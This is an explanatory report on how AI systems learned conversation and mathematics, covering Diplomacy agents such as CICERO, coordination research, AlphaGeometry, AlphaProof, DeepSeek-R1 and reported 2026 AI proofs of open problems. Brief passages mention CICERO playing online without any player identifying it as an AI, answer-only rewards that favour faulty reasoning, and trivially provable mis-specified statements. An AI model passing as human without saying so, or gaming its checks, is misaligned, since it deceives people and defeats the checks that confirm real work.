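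DORA was superhuman at the two-player game, but it could still lose. When Bakhtin and colleagues trained new agents specifically to beat it, the best won about 90 per cent of games, or 86 per cent when DORA searched for more moves. The mathematical guarantee applies only to a perfect strategy, which self-play in a large game only approximates.

### Keeping self-play close to people

One solution is to let a program improve by search or self-play but penalise it for moving too far from human behaviour. Jacob and colleagues proposed a method called piKL, in which each player maximises

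U(π) = u(π) − λ·Σₐ π(a)·ln( π(a)/τ(a) ).

Here u(π) is the expected value of the player's strategy, π. The imitation model τ gives the probability that a person would choose action a. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π is from τ, and the weight λ sets how much the difference counts. With the other players' behaviour held fixed, the best strategy has the same form as in InstructGPT's training, with the imitation model in place of the earlier version of the language model:

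π(a) ∝ τ(a)·exp( Q(a)/λ ),

where Q(a) is the expected value of action a.

Suppose people choose A 90 per cent of the time and B 10 per cent, but the program estimates that B is worth 0.2 more. With λ = 1, the program chooses A 88 per cent of the time. With λ = 0.1, this falls to 55 per cent, and with λ = 0.02 it almost always chooses B. The program also assumes the other players stay close to human play, so it will not overvalue a plan that works only if they behave like copies of the program.

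In no-press Diplomacy, piKL with λ = 0.1 predicted people's orders as well as the imitation model did, and scored 1.4 times as much as that model in games with copies of it. With λ = 0.001, piKL predicted people's orders better than ordinary search did and scored slightly higher. DORA predicted only 29.1 per cent of people's orders. The version of DORA's method that started from human data predicted 37.8 per cent, so starting from human data did not keep that agent's play close to people's.

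Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, added the penalty to self-play. Their agent, Diplodocus, modeled other players as staying fairly close to human habits but could depart further from them itself. They tested two versions against 62 people in 200 games, each with six people and one program, and nobody knew who was who. The two versions had the highest average scores among participants who played more than two games, and ranked first and third on an Elo-style scale. By contrast, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* reports that the self-play method that had been superhuman with two players did poorly in games with several people. Self-play can therefore work among people when it is kept close to human play.

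### CICERO

In the full game of Diplomacy, players negotiate privately before every turn, so the game requires both strategy and conversation. Meta's CICERO learned both. Its language model had 2.7 billion weights and trained first on internet text, then on messages from about 40,000 human games. A separate planning program used a version of piKL to predict what the other players would do, based partly on what they had said.

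The planner chose a pair of intended moves, one for CICERO and one for the player it was talking to, and the language model wrote a message to fit them. If the plan was to move into Bulgaria with Italy's help, the message might ask Italy for support there. Filters then removed messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan or revealed too much to an enemy.

Experts compared CICERO's messages, before filtering, with those of a language model that saw neither the board nor the plan. They judged 93 per cent of CICERO's messages consistent with its plan and 37 per cent high quality, compared with 76 and 21 per cent for the simpler model. The improvement matters because imitation alone trains a model to write messages like those in the data, not to choose the message that will help it win.

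Bakhtin and colleagues entered CICERO anonymously in an online league between August and October 2022. It played 40 games with 82 people, and its average score was 25.8 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who had played more than one game, and second of the 19 who had played at least five. CICERO sent about 130 messages per game, according to Meta. One player said after a game that an account might be a bot, but nobody in the league identified CICERO as an AI.

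The result is strong evidence that imitation and self-play can work together. CICERO learned English and what to expect of people from human games, and learned through self-play which positions were worth having. The result is weaker evidence about conversation in general. The players had only five minutes to negotiate each turn, which left them little time to notice strange remarks, and they were not looking for a machine. CICERO also planned its messages only around the current turn and did not model how they would affect a relationship later, which would be a serious weakness over a long acquaintance.

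### Learning to work with strangers

The failures in Overcooked led other researchers to look for ways to train good partners without human data. They usually train the agent with many different simulated partners instead of copies of itself, so that it learns to adapt.

Adaptation changes the result of the corridor example. Suppose the same two players meet ten times, and the agent starts with B but then copies whatever its partner did last. With the 90 per cent of people who always use A, it fails once and then succeeds nine times. With everyone else it succeeds every time. Its average score is 0.91, slightly better than the 0.90 of an agent that has studied people but always chooses A. An agent that starts with A and adapts scores 0.99, so knowledge about people still helps.

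Practising with a varied group of partners does not help an agent cooperate with people if the group leaves out how people behave. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person in the game Overcooked who prefers to make tomato soup. An agent that had practised with many self-taught partners ignored this preference and added onions, which made the soups worthless. All its practice partners had pursued the highest reward, so it had never worked with one that preferred something else.

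Other results are more favourable to training without human data. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) generated a set of deliberately different conventions by computer and trained an agent to work with all of them. In one Overcooked kitchen, 25 people scored higher with this agent than the 3.25 that people averaged with an expert human partner. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.045) and comes from one kitchen, but it shows that a good partner for people does not always have to learn from them.

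*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang and Liang, 2026) supports a similar conclusion. It builds on the finding that an agent trained by self-play in many environments works better with new people than one trained in a single environment. Zhang and Liang varied the partners as well, and their agent did best among the methods they compared. Training in many environments probably discourages an agent from relying on a private routine, because a routine that fits one environment will fail in the next.

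Researchers can also build human limits into the practice partners. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) generates partners from what physiologists know about human perception and movement. The partners' behaviour fell in roughly the same range as real players' behaviour, although it varied less. Agents trained with these partners matched the strongest alternatives when paired with unfamiliar programs. The researchers had planned a study with people but had not yet run it, so nobody knows whether the result will carry over to human partners.

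This gap between simulated and real people makes much of the evidence hard to interpret. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) tests its agents with other AI agents, with a model that imitates a person, and with real people, who also rate how smoothly the team worked. An agent can do well in the first two tests and still annoy a person. Speed can also distort the results, as it did in the persuasion experiments. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), the researchers slowed their agents to match human players.

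The human tests are also brief. In that study each person played three rounds of four minutes, and in the *CooT* (2025) study each played 21 games in three kitchens. Both tests measure whether strangers can make soup together, which involves a few conventions that a partner can quickly see.

### Where proof and conversation fall

A language has far too many conventions for an agent to guess. Suppose two self-taught agents assign ten words to ten objects. They could do this in 10! (3,628,800) ways, and any of them would let the two agents understand each other perfectly. Their chance of choosing the same code as English speakers is about one in 3.6 million. To identify that code, an agent would need about 22 yes-or-no answers from a person. By the same calculation, a vocabulary of 20,000 words would need about 257,000 answers, and learning grammar, manners and humor would require more.

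An agent could collect that information during conversations, as a child does, instead of from text beforehand, but it would still be learning from human behaviour. Practice with other machines cannot replace human data, because only human behaviour determines that a dog should be called "dog". Bakhtin and colleagues make the same point about agents that develop their own way of sending messages, which they say would almost certainly not be English.

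Once a machine knows the language, however, it can improve at some parts of conversation through practice. Self-play helped the negotiators get better deals and CICERO choose better plans. As with simulated pupils, this works only if the practice partner keeps responding as a person would.

Checking a proof doesn't require a partner. A proof checker accepts any valid argument, however strange it looks to a mathematician, so a machine loses nothing by developing an alien style. Mathematics is even safer than Go in this respect, because a clever Go opponent may find a weakness in a superhuman player. AlphaProof applies much the same loop of search and training to formal proofs.

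However, random attempts at a hard proof almost never produce a useful result, whereas even random play in Go does, because every game has a winner. A mathematician who wants to understand a proof, or why it matters, also needs an explanation in terms that people share, so a machine that explains proofs faces the same problem as in conversation.

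## How did machines become good at mathematics?

The first programs to do well on Olympiad problems had no human proofs to imitate. The systems that later settled famous open questions are language models, which learned from an enormous amount of human text before practising on problems with checkable answers. Ordering the main systems by how much human material they used shows what each kind of training added.

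### Geometry without human proofs

In 1978 the Chinese mathematician Wu Wen-tsün published a way to prove geometry theorems with algebra. The method gives every point coordinates, turns each condition in the problem into a polynomial equation, and eliminates the variables one at a time. If the equation for the conclusion reduces to 0 = 0, the theorem is true, apart from degenerate cases such as triangles with no area. The method also lists these cases.

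A simple example is the theorem that a triangle drawn in a semicircle has a right angle. Put the ends of the diameter at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and the third corner at (x, y). Since that corner lies on the circle, x² + y² − 1 = 0. The two sides that meet there are perpendicular if

(x + 1)(x − 1) + y² = 0.

The proof needs no diagram or insight, because multiplying out the left side gives x² + y² − 1, which we already know is zero.

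Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, tested Wu's method on 30 Olympiad geometry problems. Earlier researchers had reported that it solved ten. Sinha and colleagues solved 15 with it, although their software could not express four of the problems. On a laptop, 14 of the 15 took less than five seconds each. They also combined it with other methods.

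| Method or contestant | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Wu's method | 15 |
| Average Olympiad contestant | 15.2 |
| Wu's method with a rule-based geometry program | 21 |
| Average silver medallist | 22.9 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| Average gold medallist | 25.9 |
| AlphaGeometry with Wu's method | 27 |

Wu's method uses no training data, but a mathematician had to invent it. It therefore fits Sutton's description of knowledge that researchers build in by hand, and it can't get better with practice. In these tests it either solved a problem quickly or ran out of memory.

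AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind presented in January 2024, combines a rule-based program with a trained language model. The program works out everything that follows from the diagram. If that doesn't produce a proof, the language model adds a point or line, and the program tries again. For example, to prove that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, it helps to add the midpoint of the base, because a line from there to the opposite corner splits the triangle into two identical halves.

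The researchers taught the language model to make such suggestions without showing it any human proofs. They generated random diagrams, used the rule-based program to derive facts about them, and traced each fact back to the points it depended on. Any point used in the proof but absent from the theorem's statement became an example of a useful addition. This process produced about 100 million synthetic proofs, some 9 million of which involved an added point or line.

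AlphaGeometry's score of 25 out of 30 makes it look stronger than it was, because the researchers had selected problems that suited its formal language. It solved 54 per cent of all the Olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, according to *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025). Its successor solved 84 per cent, but the successor's language model was based on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, so some of the improvement may have come from human text. The developers also gave the successor ten times as much synthetic data and a rule-based program that was about 100 times faster.

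Geometry suits this approach unusually well because a short list of rules can generate endless theorems with proofs. Nobody has an equally effective generator for number theory or combinatorics, so DeepMind needed another source of problems for those subjects.

### How AlphaProof learned from a proof checker

AlphaProof's verifier is Lean, a programming language that people can also use to write mathematics. Microsoft developed it in the early 2010s to check that software worked as intended. Mathematicians took notice in 2021, when Peter Scholze, a leading figure in the field, asked Lean's users to check a complicated new proof of his. Convergent Research, which Marblestone runs, later helped Lean's developers set up a nonprofit to maintain the language, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026).

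In Lean, a statement is a type of object, and a proof is an object of that type. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Applying the function to a proof of something else causes an error. A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks every such step.

*AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (Google DeepMind, 2024) and *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, Nature, 2025) describe how AlphaProof learned.

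1. The researchers pretrained a network on code and mathematical text, then trained it to imitate about 300,000 individual steps from proofs that people had written in Lean.

2. They trained a version of Gemini to translate about one million problems from ordinary language into Lean. It produced several translations of each, for a total of about 80 million formal statements.

3. AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove each statement. Its network proposes possible steps and estimates how promising the resulting position is, and a search explores the best ones, as AlphaZero does with moves in a game. To prove that n² + n is always even, a possible step is to treat even and odd values of n separately. Lean then returns two smaller statements to prove.

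4. When the search finds a complete proof that Lean accepts, training makes the steps in it more likely.

5. The improved network returns to the statements it could not settle before, and some of them are now within reach.

AlphaProof can learn even from a mistranslated problem. If the translator leaves out a condition and makes a true statement false, AlphaProof can still practice by disproving it. In a contest, though, a mistranslation could lead it to prove the wrong thing, so people translated the 2024 Olympiad problems by hand.

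AlphaProof also kept training during the contest. It generated variations on each problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and practised on those until it could prove the original. It solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the contest's hardest, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving the formal version. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

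Together the systems scored 28 points out of 42, one short of gold. One problem took them minutes and the others up to three days, while the contestants had nine hours in total. The result is strong evidence that a machine could find the proofs, but the extra time favors the systems in any comparison with the teenage contestants.

AlphaProof also depended on people more than AlphaGo Zero did, because random statements in Lean are mostly trivial or pointless. A million problems written by people gave AlphaProof exercises worth solving, from easy to hard. Most came without human solutions, so its proofs could go beyond what it had seen.

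### Gold medals in ordinary language

The next successful systems were general language models that did not need Lean. They wrote out a long chain of reasoning before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives the best public account of how such a model learns. It describes an experimental model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

DeepSeek started with an ordinary pretrained model. In the reinforcement stage the model received problems with known answers, but no worked solutions. For each problem it wrote a group of attempts, and a simple program compared the final answers with the correct one. If attempt i earns the reward rᵢ, the strength of the correction is

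Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Suppose four of 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes every word of a right attempt somewhat more likely and every word of a wrong attempt less likely. If all 16 are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

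DeepSeek tested the model on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. At the start, the model solved 15.6 per cent of the 2024 problems on an average attempt. After training it solved 71 per cent, or 77.9 per cent according to the later version of the paper in Nature. Its attempts also became much longer, and it began to check its work and go back when something failed, although DeepSeek had not given it examples of this in this stage.

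Checking a final answer is easier than checking a proof. But a model can reach the right number by a faulty argument, and training that checks only the answer will reward it anyway. The International Mathematical Olympiad requires full proofs, so success at the AIME did not guarantee success there.

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each fully solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 points, the minimum for a gold medal. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limits. The Olympiad's markers graded Google DeepMind's answers, and three former medallists graded OpenAI's.

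Neither company published a full account of its training. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to train such a system. The researchers asked experts to grade written proofs, trained a language model to predict the grades, and then used that model as the grader in reinforcement learning. This grader is closer to InstructGPT's reward model than to Lean, because it learned its standard from people. It can grade any proof written in ordinary language, but it can make mistakes. The system trained this way also reached gold standard on the 2025 problems.

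Progress on harder questions was just as fast. FrontierMath is the research organisation Epoch AI's collection of unpublished problems with answers that a program can check. Its fourth tier is meant to resemble research. When Epoch AI launched that tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the problems. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6 per cent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI had corrected many of the problems and reduced the tier from 50 to 43, but the corrections could account for only a small part of the improvement.

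### Open problems in 2026

Every FrontierMath problem has a known answer, but in autumn 2026 AI systems began to prove statements that nobody had been able to prove, including some of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these problems in 2000 and offers $1 million for each. Mathematicians had solved only one before 2026.

The first claim concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time, which they call a blowup. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that a blowup is possible, along with a version in Lean. In the proof, a vortex spirals inwards and stretches, and its core shrinks as it spins faster.

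According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 copies of an unreleased model worked together for 88 hours. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote roughly 130 billion tokens. Another model then spent 17 hours on the Lean version. The 130 billion tokens amount to nearly 100 billion words, more than a thousand times as many as a child hears in ten years.

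The fluid in OpenAI's proof starts at rest, and an outside force pushes it. Clay's official statement allows such a force, so the proof may settle the prize problem, but it leaves open whether a fluid can blow up by itself. On 20 November Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a 79-page paper claiming that a fluid can. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, the two had not yet released a file of numerical data that other mathematicians need to check an important step.

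OpenAI continued with results in many other fields. In early October it released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs, and warned that the rest might contain errors. On 26 October it announced three more major results. They included a proof in every dimension of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a needle needs to turn around, and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held belief about how fast any program could solve certain problems.

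The third concerned Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe most of the fundamental forces. Solving the Millennium problem requires proving that the theory is mathematically sound and that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved only the first part. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes Edward Witten, a physicist who helped write the official problem, calling the proof a "very important milestone". He thinks the second part is probably far from solved.

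The most famous result came on 20 November, the day of the second Navier–Stokes paper, when Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's language model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that every point where a certain function equals zero lies on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. If so, the number of primes up to any given number stays as close as possible to the standard estimate. Many published theorems assume that the hypothesis is true.

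Alpöge released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a paper. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and are almost always wrong. A Lean proof is much easier to test than the usual claim, because nobody has to follow the argument to check it for gaps.

### What a machine check settles

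A proof checker doesn't check whether a formal statement is the one people meant to prove. Suppose someone defines "a zero of Riemann's function" so badly that no number qualifies. The statement that every zero lies on the critical line would then be true, and Lean would accept a short, worthless proof of it.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers ruled out such problems in a day. Specialists had already examined the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, the shared library of definitions and theorems built by Lean's users. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's files and got the same results. Two independent tools then confirmed that his theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly.

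Finally, the volunteers exported the raw proof and ran it through several checkers written in different programming languages, since a bug in one is unlikely to appear in all the others. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an invalid argument. Using the exported proof also protected the checks from any malicious code in the original files. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

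People have rarely, if ever, been more certain than this about a long proof so soon after its release. The evidence for the other results varies a good deal.

| Result | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Lean proof, certified by the Lean and Mathlib communities and checked with several independent programs |
| Generalised Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge's claim; the communities certified only the original hypothesis |
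| Navier–Stokes blowup with an outside force | OpenAI's Lean proof; mathematicians believe it is correct, and Clay is reviewing it |
| Navier–Stokes blowup without a force | A paper with essential data missing |
| Yang–Mills theory is mathematically sound | Published Lean proof; five physicists chosen by OpenAI checked that it addresses the right problem |
| Kakeya conjecture and Exponential Time Hypothesis | OpenAI published the model's output, and experts had begun to study it |

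The Navier–Stokes proof shows another limit of machine checking. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean code did not match its written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem is still proved, but Lean has not checked the written proof that people are trying to read.

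Machine-written proofs are already hard to understand. James Maynard, a Fields medalist, told NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that mathematicians had found it very difficult to gain any understanding from the 166-page manuscript. The five physicists who examined the Yang–Mills result said they did not claim to fully understand its 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not yet published when they approved the Lean version. Nobody has read all of the Riemann proof, and Alpöge admits that he does not yet understand all its arguments.

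Mathematicians disagree about how much this matters. Anyone who wants to rely on the Riemann hypothesis can now do so. But mathematicians also value proofs for the methods they introduce, and a method is of little use to people who can't find it among 17 million lines of code. Before awarding its prize, the Clay Mathematics Institute requires that a solution has been in print for at least two years and gained general acceptance. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the rules dated from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided whether to award the prize for the Riemann hypothesis.

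### What people contributed

Alpöge worked with Claude on the Riemann proof for about six weeks and steered Claude towards an approach he thought promising. Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics, and he wrote that it "far outpaced" him near the end. By this account, Claude supplied decisive ideas, but Alpöge chose the problem and the direction. Outsiders cannot easily measure the two contributions because only he and Claude were there.

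OpenAI's systems seem to have worked with less guidance, although they too built on human research. The Yang–Mills proof extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Witten suspects that ten mathematicians like Balaban could have completed the proof by the 1990s. Mathematicians had also been getting close to the Navier–Stokes result, and OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours of progress by others.

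Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent nearly a year on closely related problems and had used OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, which held their drafts. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on those drafts. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), the company at first said that nobody had looked up the pair's work, but that it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. It later said that an internal investigation had shown that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system, even through training, but nobody outside the company has confirmed this.

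An earlier episode shows how easily a model's borrowing can go unnoticed. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists the problems, replied that the model had found solutions in existing papers. His site had described the problems as open only because he did not know of those papers. The model had done a useful literature search, but it had not solved the problems itself. The Riemann proof is different because there was no known proof for Claude to find.

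### Does practice add ability or bring it out?

Every leading system described so far, apart from the first AlphaGeometry, began with a model trained on human text. When DeepSeek-R1-Zero improved from 15.6 to 71 per cent on the AIME, it may have learned new mathematics by trial and error or learned to reliably use what it had already picked up from people.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, looked for the answer by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

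pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If the model solves a problem only 2 per cent of the time, its chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. In an ordinary test, the same problem would look far too hard for it.

Suppose reinforcement learning produces a model that always solves 60 per cent of a set of problems and never solves the rest, while the original model has a 2 per cent chance of solving any problem on each attempt. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 60 per cent and the original about 2 per cent. By 46 attempts, the original can be expected to have solved more problems than the trained model, and by 100 it will have solved about 87 per cent. Training has made the model far more reliable, but it can no longer solve some problems that the original could.

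Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and reasoning about pictures. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the originals caught up and usually overtook them when both had many. The originals could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could. The researchers concluded that this kind of training mostly makes a model use good lines of reasoning more often, and narrows the range it tries. Distillation from a stronger model did enable the student model to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

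*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers more striking evidence for this view. The researchers trained a model from Alibaba's Qwen family with random rewards, which carried no information about which answers were right. Its score on a standard mathematics test still rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 points when the rewards were correct. Random rewards cannot teach mathematics, so most of the improvement must have come from habits the model already had, such as reasoning in computer code. But models from other families gained little or nothing from random rewards, so the result is evidence about Qwen more than about reinforcement learning in general.

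One objection to the pass@k comparison is that a model may guess. An AIME answer is one of only 1,000 numbers, so a program guessing at random would have about a 63 per cent chance of being right at least once in 1,000 attempts. Yue and colleagues read some of the successful solutions to hard problems and found valid reasoning among them. The pattern also appeared in programming, where a lucky guess is much less likely. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as successful only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct. By this measure, the trained models kept an advantage on some tests even with many attempts. However, the researchers used another language model to judge the reasoning, so their result depends on its judgement.

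Other researchers thought that the training in such experiments had been too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic. The trained model succeeded on some tasks where the original failed however many attempts it had. The gains were largest on tasks where the original was weakest, including logic puzzles of a kind it had rarely seen. On mathematics problems that the original already handled well, the extra training often did little to widen the range of problems it could solve. The original model had also learned from the answers of a larger reasoning model, so the experiment did not begin from human text alone.

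Both sides may be partly right, because making each step more reliable can allow a model to produce a completely new result. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps, and the original model gets each one right 30 per cent of the time. It will complete the proof about once in 29 billion attempts. If practice raises that rate to 95 per cent, the model will complete the proof more than a third of the time. The original model could already produce every step, and in principle the whole proof, but nobody could have obtained the proof by asking it again and again.

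Practice of this kind can also build on itself. Once the model can complete 20-step proofs, it can use them as single steps in longer ones. AlphaProof's training worked this way, and so did that of AlphaGo Zero, which became much better than any human player. Experiments that stop after a few hundred training steps may miss most of what reinforcement learning can do, but they do show that most of the skill early in training comes from human text.

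### Learning mathematics without human text

The clearest test of whether mathematics requires human examples is to train a system without them. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes Minimo, the system that comes closest to AlphaGo Zero. Its network starts with random weights and is trained on no human text. The researchers give it only a set of axioms, such as those of arithmetic or logic, and a program that checks each step.

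Minimo makes up its own theorems. The network proposes a statement, which the checker's rules ensure is at least grammatical, and then Minimo searches for a proof. Statements that are trivial or that it cannot prove are of little use, so training steers the network towards statements that it can prove only with difficulty. A failed attempt at one theorem may still contain a proof of another, and Minimo learns from these proofs too, which helps with the shortage of rewards.

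The method worked on a small scale. As training continued, Minimo proposed and proved harder statements, and it got better at proving some elementary theorems that people had written. Those theorems came from an introduction to logic and a beginners' game about whole numbers, and were far below Olympiad level.

Better-known systems with "zero" in their names keep more of the human contribution. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a single language model both to set itself programming puzzles and to solve them. Each puzzle consists of a short program, its input and its output, with one of the three hidden. A computer checks the solution by running the program. The model earns a reward for setting a puzzle that depends on how often it then solves it:

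reward = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and 0 otherwise,

where s is its success rate. A puzzle that it solves in two of eight attempts earns 0.75, while one that it always or never solves earns nothing.

The training used no human puzzles, yet the model improved at both mathematics and programming, and did better overall than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of human-chosen problems. But it began as a Qwen model already pretrained on a great deal of mathematics and code. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also starts with a pretrained model. One copy sets mathematical problems for another, and the solver's most common answer counts as correct. Without a real verifier, these answers became less reliable as the problems got harder.

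| System | Network at the start | Where the problems came from | What judged the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimo | Random | The system itself | Proof checker |
| AlphaGeometry | Random | Computer-generated diagrams | Rule-based geometry program |
| Absolute Zero | Pretrained on text | The system itself | Running the code |
| R-Zero | Pretrained on text | The system itself | Its own most common answer |
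| AlphaProof | Pretrained on text and code | People, plus its own variations | Lean |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Pretrained on text | People | Known answers |

AlphaGeometry is the only system in the table that came close to gold-medal standard without human text or proofs, and only in one subject where people had already written a good set of rules. Minimo's results are too limited to show that the same approach would fail elsewhere. The researchers used a small network and very little computing power compared with AlphaProof, let alone 10,000 copies of a leading language model. No one has published an attempt to learn mathematics from axioms alone on that scale.

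Minimo rates theorems by how hard they are to prove, so a long, pointless identity can score higher than a simple fact that other proofs use constantly. More computing power would not automatically solve this problem. Unlike the rules of Go, the axioms of arithmetic don't specify a goal, and so far the systems that prove important theorems have learned from people which theorems are important.

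## Which skill came first, and who predicted it?

By most measures, machines learned to converse before they became good at mathematics, though by some the gap was only months. If conversation has to hold up over a long acquaintance, mathematics came first. Many forecasters got the order right, but they expected a gap of decades and were far too pessimistic about mathematics.

### The six thresholds, with dates

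The table below adds the first well-known program in each field for comparison.

| Threshold | First to reach it | Date | Method | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early theorem prover | Logic Theorist | 1956 | Hand-written search rules | Firm, but only for elementary logic |
| Early chatbot | ELIZA | 1966 | Hand-written reply rules | Firm, but interrogators usually see through it |
| Passing for human in a short test | GPT-4.5 with a persona | 2025 | Human text, then human ratings | Firm for five minutes of typing |
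| Outdoing skilled people at a social task | Language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 | 2025–26 | Human text, then further training | Firm for persuading strangers by text |
| Holding up over long acquaintance | No system yet | – | – | Nobody has run a test lasting months |
| Olympiad gold | Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind | July 2025 | Human text, then reinforcement learning | Firm, though the companies published few details |
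| New research results | OpenAI's unreleased model; Claude with Levent Alpöge | Autumn 2026 | Human text, then further training | Very firm that the Riemann proof is valid, less so on who supplied which ideas |
| Work beyond the best mathematicians | Possibly the same systems | Late 2026 at the earliest | As above | Unsettled, because people still chose most of the problems |

Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist, which proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a famous textbook of logic. ELIZA came ten years later and mostly turned people's own words into questions, yet people credited it with intelligence and empathy (Schneier on Security, *Chatbots and Human Conversation*, 2024). Mathematics therefore came first at the most basic level. But neither program learned anything, so we can't draw conclusions from this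 early lead about imitation or self-taught skill.

The order reverses for what most people would call fluent conversation, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, 32 months before the first Olympiad gold. GPT-4.5 passed the strict version of the short Turing test only a few months before the Olympiad. Anyone who accepts a looser version, with Turing's 30 per cent as the pass mark, would have to date the achievement to 2014. In that year a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, convinced 33 per cent of the judges at a London contest that it was human, but it could not have held a sensible conversation about most subjects.

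Three levels of each skill give nine pairs of a conversation threshold and a mathematics threshold. Conversation came first in five pairs and mathematics in three. The ninth, which pairs long acquaintance with work beyond the best mathematicians, is still undecided. Moving some of the dates by half a year would change these counts.

### Does conversation fit Moravec's paradox?

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers find formal reasoning easy but struggle with perception and movement, which any toddler can manage. He attributed this to evolution, arguing that the longer natural selection has worked on a skill, the better the brain's solution is likely to be and the harder it is for engineers to match.

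In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI argued that a skill's evolutionary age isn't enough to predict how hard it is for machines. Animals have communicated for a very long time, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Epoch AI therefore added a second condition, that being better at the skill must have greatly improved survival and reproduction. An animal that communicates unusually well gains little if others can't understand it, so there was little selection for communication until human culture took off. Sight and movement meet both conditions, but language and abstract reasoning don't, so they should be easier for machines, especially machines that can train on far more examples than a person meets in a lifetime.

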